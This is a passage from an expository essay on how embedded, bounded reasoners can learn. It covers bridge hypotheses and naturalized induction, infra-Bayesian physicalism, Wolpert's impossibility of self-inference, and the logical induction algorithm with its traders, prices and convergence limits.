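Being inside a larger world also does not guarantee that an agent will run short of memory. An agent that only has to predict the even process needs two states, however large the universe around it is. An agent alone in an empty grid has nothing to adapt to. The argument for unending adaptation assumes that the world keeps supplying more useful information than the agent can hold. That assumption is plausible for people and for present machines, but it does not follow merely from the agent being part of a larger world.

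### Which physical events are the observations

The courier and the one-bit agent at least know what their observations are. An agent that is a region of the world has no labelled input channel, so it has to work out which physical events its data come from. Naturalized induction is the problem of how such an agent can learn about a world that contains it. *Building Phenomenological Bridges*, a LessWrong post, illustrates the difficulty with a sequence of colours, cyan (C), yellow (Y) and magenta (M):

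CYYM CYYY CYCM CYYY ????

An imaginary agent called Cai believes that it is the black tile in the middle of a 3×3 grid of white, grey and black tiles. Cai supposes that each group of four colours shows the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order. It considers two explanations:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| How tiles cause colours | Black looks cyan, white looks yellow, grey looks magenta | The same, except that a grey tile to the north looks cyan |
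| How tiles change | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, with extra rules for when tiles turn black or white | Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades |
| Next four colours | CYCM | CMCM |

Hypotheses A and B both fit all 16 colours so far. A has the simpler link between the world and Cai's experience, while B has the simpler physics. When the next four colours arrive, the western tile will distinguish A from B, but other pairs of hypotheses will still fit.

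The post calls such a link a bridge hypothesis. If an agent accepts bridges of any complexity, it can defend absurd physics, for instance that the universe is a single apricot whose atoms each have a separate link to some experience. If it insists on the simplest bridge, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its sensations. The agent therefore has to weigh the combined complexity of its physics and its bridge. A fixed bridge built in by its designers could turn out wrong, because they don't know the final laws of physics either and the agent's hardware may change.

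Cai's picture of itself can't be right, because a single tile with three possible shades could not do Cai's reasoning. Soares describes a similar failure in a cut-down Solomonoff predictor, which considers only programs that are shorter than l bits and run for at most t steps per turn. With l = 20 and t = 1,000, it has about a million programs to run, which can take a billion steps per turn. Any world that computes this predictor needs at least as many steps, far more than the 1,000 the predictor allows, so the predictor gives zero probability to every world that contains it.

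Soares lists three open questions for a theory of naturalized induction:

- Which worlds should the agent consider? They should be worlds that contain it, but nobody has an agreed definition of what it means for a world to contain a program.
- What counts as success, if the world can change the agent and the agent can build itself new sensors?
- How should the agent measure the simplicity of a possible world?

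### Searching a universe for one's own program

Infra-Bayesian physicalism, a theory by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, is one formal approach to this problem. It builds on infra-Bayesianism, which deals with worlds too complicated for any of the agent's hypotheses to describe in full. Kosoy explained both theories to Filan in *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*.

An ordinary Bayesian can go wrong about something simple because of something it doesn't understand. Suppose the bits in even positions are 1 60% of the time, and those in odd positions are 0 80% of the time. The agent considers two hypotheses:

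- The even bits are 1 60% of the time, and the odd bits are fair coin tosses.
- The even bits are 1 40% of the time, and the odd bits are 0 80% of the time.

Each pair of bits gives on average 0.12 bits of evidence for the first hypothesis and 0.28 for the second. The agent becomes certain of the second and so is wrong about the even bits, although it started with a hypothesis that described them correctly. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions instead of a single one, so it can state that 60% of the even bits are 1 and leave the odd bits open. The agent picks the action whose worst expected result across the set is best. If the true distribution is in the set, the agent gets at least that worst-case result on average.

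Under physicalism, a Kosoy–Appel agent states its hypotheses about the universe as a whole. Kosoy illustrates the reason with an agent that has a towel thrown over its camera. If the agent states its hypotheses in terms of its own pixels, "the laws of physics change whenever every pixel is black" is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics. In terms of particles, it is an absurd law, because nothing about that camera is physically special. A Kosoy–Appel agent knows its own source code and looks for the places in each hypothetical universe where that code is running. It should expect to observe the inputs that the code receives there. If the code runs nowhere in that universe, the agent can more or less ignore the hypothesis.

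This replaces a separate bridge for every kind of sensor with a single rule, and it lets the agent reason about times before it existed. But it depends heavily on how one defines running a program, which is Soares's first question. The agent also has to know its own code, whereas people had to discover that they think with their brains. An ideal agent can search a universe to find itself, but an agent smaller than its universe can only do this approximately.

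### A question no device can answer correctly

Even an agent that has solved the problem of bridges and has as much memory, input and time as it wants can't know everything about a world that contains it, as Wolpert (2017) argues in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*. Wolpert describes observing, predicting, remembering and controlling all as a device taking up a question at one time and giving a yes-or-no answer at another. Taking up the question and giving the answer are both physical events, so the history of the universe determines both.

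The device infers a quantity if, for each value the quantity can have, there is a question to which it answers yes when the quantity has that value and no otherwise, in every possible history in which it takes up that question. To infer tomorrow's weather, for example, it needs one question about rain that it always answers correctly, another about snow, and so on.

It follows that no device can infer its own answer:

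1. The answer has two possible values, yes and no, so the device needs a question for each.
2. The question for "no" must be one to which it answers yes exactly when its answer is no.
3. If it answers yes, its answer is not no, so it should have answered no. If it answers no, its answer is no, so it should have answered yes. There is no such question.

Ismael's computer, which cannot truthfully answer whether its next word will be "no", is an example of Wolpert's limits. His definition does not depend on how the device works or on the laws of physics. The limits apply even in a small, finite universe without chaos, and would apply even to a device more powerful than any computer.

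The theorem still allows most kinds of self-knowledge. A device may infer its own temperature. It may also remember today's answer tomorrow, because tomorrow's answer is a different event. A second device can also infer the first one's answer. But if each can take up any question regardless of what the other is doing, they cannot both infer each other's answers. Suppose the first device's question is whether the second will answer no, and the second's is whether the first will answer yes. The first is right only if their answers differ, and the second only if they match, so they cannot both be right.

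## A reasoner that learns without senses

Wolpert's limits would apply even to a device with unlimited computing power. Many other questions stay open only because nobody has done the calculation yet. The definition of π determines whether its 87,653rd decimal digit is a 7, so finding out takes no observation of the world. Someone who hasn't worked it out can still reasonably assign a 10% probability to the digit being a 7, and can change that probability just by thinking.

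Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that deals only with this kind of uncertainty. It has no senses and learns only what follows from a fixed set of axioms.

Standard probability theory rules out such a reasoner. It requires B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. If the digit is a 7, every statement implies that it is a 7, including 1 + 1 = 2. So anyone certain that 1 + 1 = 2 would also have to be certain of the digit.

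### Prices and traders

Each day, the reasoner assigns probabilities to sentences in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic. Meanwhile, a slow theorem-prover adds to a list of proved statements. On day n, for instance, the list might contain every theorem with a proof of at most n characters.

Garrabrant and colleagues judge the probabilities by treating them as prices. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and the reasoner has to buy and sell shares at its own prices. It trades with computer programs, called traders, that see all the prices so far, including today's, and place orders. A trader's computing time on day n can grow no faster than a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³.

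Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 11, the trader has risked at most the $5 it paid for ten shares. After 1,000 days, its shares have cost $500 and are worth $1,000, and the gain keeps growing. A trader exploits the reasoner if it can gain without limit while risking only a limited loss. A logical inductor is a reasoner that no such trader can exploit.

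Some sentences have neither a proof nor a disproof, so shares in them never pay out. The definition therefore gives a trader's holdings a value under each assignment of truth values that fits the proofs so far. Suppose there is a proof of "A or B" but no proof of either one alone. A trader that buys ten shares of A at 20 cents each and ten of B at 30 cents each has paid $5 for holdings worth at least $10. It can make this profit without knowing what A and B are about.

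### Betting on distant digits of π

Suppose that on day n the reasoner has to price the claim that digit number 10ⁿ of π is a 7, and that the theorem-prover works out another million digits every day. The prover is ahead until day 6, and then falls behind:

| Day | Digit in question | Day on which the prover reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 10 million | 10 |
| 8 | 100 million | 100 |
| 9 | 1 billion | 1,000 |
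| 12 | 1 trillion | 1,000,000 |

About one digit in ten is a 7, as far as anyone has checked. If the price stayed at 30 cents, a trader could sell a share in each new claim and pay out only 10 cents on average. If it stayed at 5 cents, a trader could profit by buying. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price approaches 10 cents if no trader can pick out in advance a series of days on which 7s come up more or less often than one time in ten. Their own example uses digit positions that grow much faster than 10ⁿ.

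The price of each claim still moves to $1 or $0 after the prover reaches the digit. Until then, the prices of the ten claims about a digit's value should add up to about $1, because otherwise a trader could profit by buying or selling all ten.

An inductor can do better than rely on a frequency if the claims follow a pattern. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but each run takes far longer than the last. The claim that run n will output one of these numbers is quick to write down. As n grows, the inductor's price for that claim on day n approaches $1, no matter how long it would take to check the claim by running the program.

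It isn't obvious that suitable prices exist, since there are infinitely many traders. On day n, the algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues construct finds them as follows:

1. It takes the first n traders from a list of all efficient ones and keeps each within a budget.
2. It combines their orders into one, with weights that halve from each trader to the next.
3. It searches for prices at which the combined order can gain at most 2^(−n) dollars, whatever turns out to be true.

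These gains add up to less than $1 over all days, so no trader on the list can gain without limit. The halving weights work like a prior, because traders early in the list influence the prices most.

Step 3 works because a trader's orders have to change continuously with the prices. Between a price at which it buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. This continuity also lets the inductor deal with questions about itself. For each day n, there is a sentence that is true exactly when its own price on that day is below 80 cents. These sentences are a form of Putnam's construction, which defeats every computable predictor. The inductor can't predict them either, but its prices for them settle so close to 80 cents that no trader can profit from the difference. Wolpert's device can't give an intermediate value like this, because it must answer yes or no.

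### What replaces input and memory

The algorithm's input is the list of proofs. It represents sentences only as numbers, so one day's input might be that sentence 8517 is false and that either sentence 92305 or sentence 19666 is true.

The same list could carry observations. Garrabrant and colleagues add symbols whose values the axioms don't settle, and these could stand for the bits of a data stream. In the limit, the inductor gives any string of such bits at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the Solomonoff predictor gives it. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, a shorter paper by the same group (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017), lists this ability to learn from data among the inductor's main properties, with the condition "given enough time to think".

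Without observations, the reasoner could produce the list itself by running the theorem-prover, which is a program. Anyone with that program and enough time could write out the list in advance, so it carries zero bits in Shannon's sense. The reasoner can therefore learn from the list with no input channel, just as any agent without input can compute what its prior implies. It cannot learn anything its axioms don't settle, such as how a coin landed.

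The inductor's memory consists of the proofs so far and the record of past prices. The algorithm needs both to work out how much of its budget each trader has left. An inductor that runs its own theorem-prover could recompute this entire history from its program and the number of the current day, so its memory only saves it time. This would not be true of a machine that tossed coins, because it could not recover the results once it had forgotten them.

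Temporary damage to the prices also does no lasting harm. Someone could set every price to zero on day 23, or change the prices on any finite number of days, and the sequence of prices would still satisfy the criterion, because only gains that grow without limit count as exploitation.

A logical inductor needs more and more storage because the list of proofs and the number of traders both keep growing. A finite deterministic machine without input eventually repeats itself, so a finite version of this reasoner would have to stop learning at some point.

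### Why computing time cannot be removed

A day in this model is a stage of computation. If someone switched the machine off for a year, it would resume with the same beliefs, and a faster machine would reach the same beliefs sooner. The reasoner also has a clock, because every trader receives the day's number and gets more computing time as that number grows.

A learner that watches coin tosses would still have something to learn if it could compute instantly, because the next toss hasn't happened yet. A logical inductor that completed infinitely many steps at once would have nothing left to learn. It would price every theorem at $1 and every refuted sentence at zero, so it would know every digit of π. Sentences that the axioms leave open would keep prices in between, but further computation couldn't change them.

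All the theorems follow from the axioms whether or not anyone derives them. This reasoner can learn only because it derives them one after another.

### No guarantee of speed

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every price converges. For example, a price could not swing between 40 and 60 cents forever, because a trader could keep buying at the lower price and selling at the higher one. In the limit, the prices also obey the laws of probability. But these results put no useful bound on how long this takes.

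In the proof of the result about π, the trader holds at most one unsettled share at a time. If the prover computes a million digits a day, the trader could make its first bet on day 7 and settle it on day 10. The bet it makes on day 10 settles on day 10,000. The next one concerns digit number 10^10,000 and settles on day 10^9,994. A cleverer trader could spread its money over many small bets and correct the price sooner, but the theorem doesn't establish how much sooner.

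The running time is also enormous. The algorithm searches through possible lists of prices and checks each one against every combination of truth values. For 100 sentences, there can be 2^100 combinations. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal" and intend the algorithm as a theoretical model, like the Solomonoff predictor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that the theory also sets no upper limit on what a bounded reasoner can achieve and gives no usable estimate of how much computation a task needs.

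The criterion is very demanding in some ways. A program can compute the nth digit of π in polynomial time, so some trader can compute it by day n, and for large enough n the inductor must also get it right by then. The same applies to every other calculation of this kind, useful or not, because the algorithm has no way to select which calculations are worth doing.

Under the criterion, if the axioms cannot prove that the program whose runs keep getting longer always outputs 0, 1 or 2, the inductor never becomes certain of the general claim, but it still becomes nearly certain of each new case.

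### Other accounts of limited reasoners

In *Limited agents need approximate induction*, Manfred (2015) considers a Solomonoff predictor limited to fewer programs, each stopped after a set time. Given 50 years of stock prices, this limited predictor would find nothing useful, because it accepts only programs that reproduce the data exactly. Practical methods smooth the data, discard some of it as noise and use models that are partly wrong.

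Manfred shows how to fit such models into Solomonoff's framework. Suppose a model gets 1% of a million bits wrong. Adding a list of the 10,000 errors turns it into an exact program. If the data are divided into blocks of 1,000 bits, each error takes about 10 bits to locate, so the corrections take about 100,000 bits. The corrected program is shorter than the data if the model takes less than about 900,000 bits.

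A prediction that the model will be wrong next time needs one more correction, which makes it about 1,000 times less likely. This overstates the reliability of a model that is right 99 times out of 100. Blocks of 100 bits would give odds of about 100 to 1, but Manfred leaves open whether the best block length gives the right odds in general. The post also doesn't explain how an agent should find good models. A commenter replied that machine learning already has methods for this, such as networks that learn to predict their own future inputs.

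An approximate model in Manfred's scheme has to predict the data, or at least a smoothed version of them, but a trader in a logical inductor can contribute without predicting anything, by detecting that two prices are inconsistent.

Neither theory covers decisions, which are the subject of *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023). Their agent faces a series of choices, including bets on digits of π. It has to test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those that reliably predict high rewards. If a hypothesis keeps predicting an average reward of 30 cents from a ticket that pays $1 when a distant digit of π is a 7, the agent should learn to ignore that hypothesis. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that such agents learn to value both random and apparently random lotteries at their average reward.

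In bets like these, a finite calculation eventually determines the payment. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) considers claims that no finite calculation can settle, and shows why checking ever larger ranges of numbers doesn't solve the problem. For example, there is no largest whole number, but the numbers from 1 to t always have a largest, t, so every finite check gives the wrong answer.

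Logical induction has also attracted interest as a basis for theories of embedded agency, partly because an inductor learns to predict its own beliefs. Suppose a motor raises an arm whenever a predictor is confident enough that the arm will rise. The predictor could learn that its own confidence causes the arm to rise. A theory could then define actions as beliefs that make themselves true, instead of assuming from the start that an agent has a set of possible actions.

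The post *agents as webs of beliefs* describes an agent whose beliefs fit with nearby beliefs but not necessarily with all its others. A single probability distribution cannot represent such an agent, but a logical inductor's prices can be inconsistent with one another on any given day. *Some thoughts* discusses these ideas and includes the objection that logical induction is still too general to single out the parts of agency that matter in practice. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives a more specific use, in which one program estimates whether another will cooperate while still searching for a proof.

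### Is it only delayed deduction?

One might object that none of this is induction, because every digit of π follows from its definition and a theorem's proof determines its final price. A machine that priced every sentence at zero until a proof appeared would end up with the same price for each theorem as this reasoner. On this view, the reasoner is doing deduction and guessing until it finds a proof.

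But the guesses are inductive. If an inductor puts a price of 10 cents on a bet that a distant digit of π is a 7, that price depends on how earlier bets turned out, much as the doctor's expectation depends on her earlier patients. The inductor has not deduced the price, and nobody has even proved that 7s make up a tenth of π's digits.

Such expectations can also be wrong. In 1919 the mathematician George Pólya conjectured that, for every whole number n from 2 onwards, at least half of the numbers from 1 to n have an odd number of prime factors, counting repeats. This is true for every n below 906,150,257, where it first fails.

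Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, to whom Srinivasa Ramanujan sent many results without proofs. After checking enough of them, Hardy could reasonably trust the next one before he had a proof. The machine that waits for proofs would give Ramanujan's thousandth result no more credit than his first.

The objection is still correct in that the reasoner gains no information in Shannon's sense, since its program already determines everything it will find out. Whether this rules out induction depends on what counts as an observation. The reasoner makes no observations if an observation has to give the learner information about the outside world. But if an observation only has to settle a question the learner could not settle before, a finished calculation counts as one, and the reasoner uses finished calculations to form expectations about unfinished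 ones.
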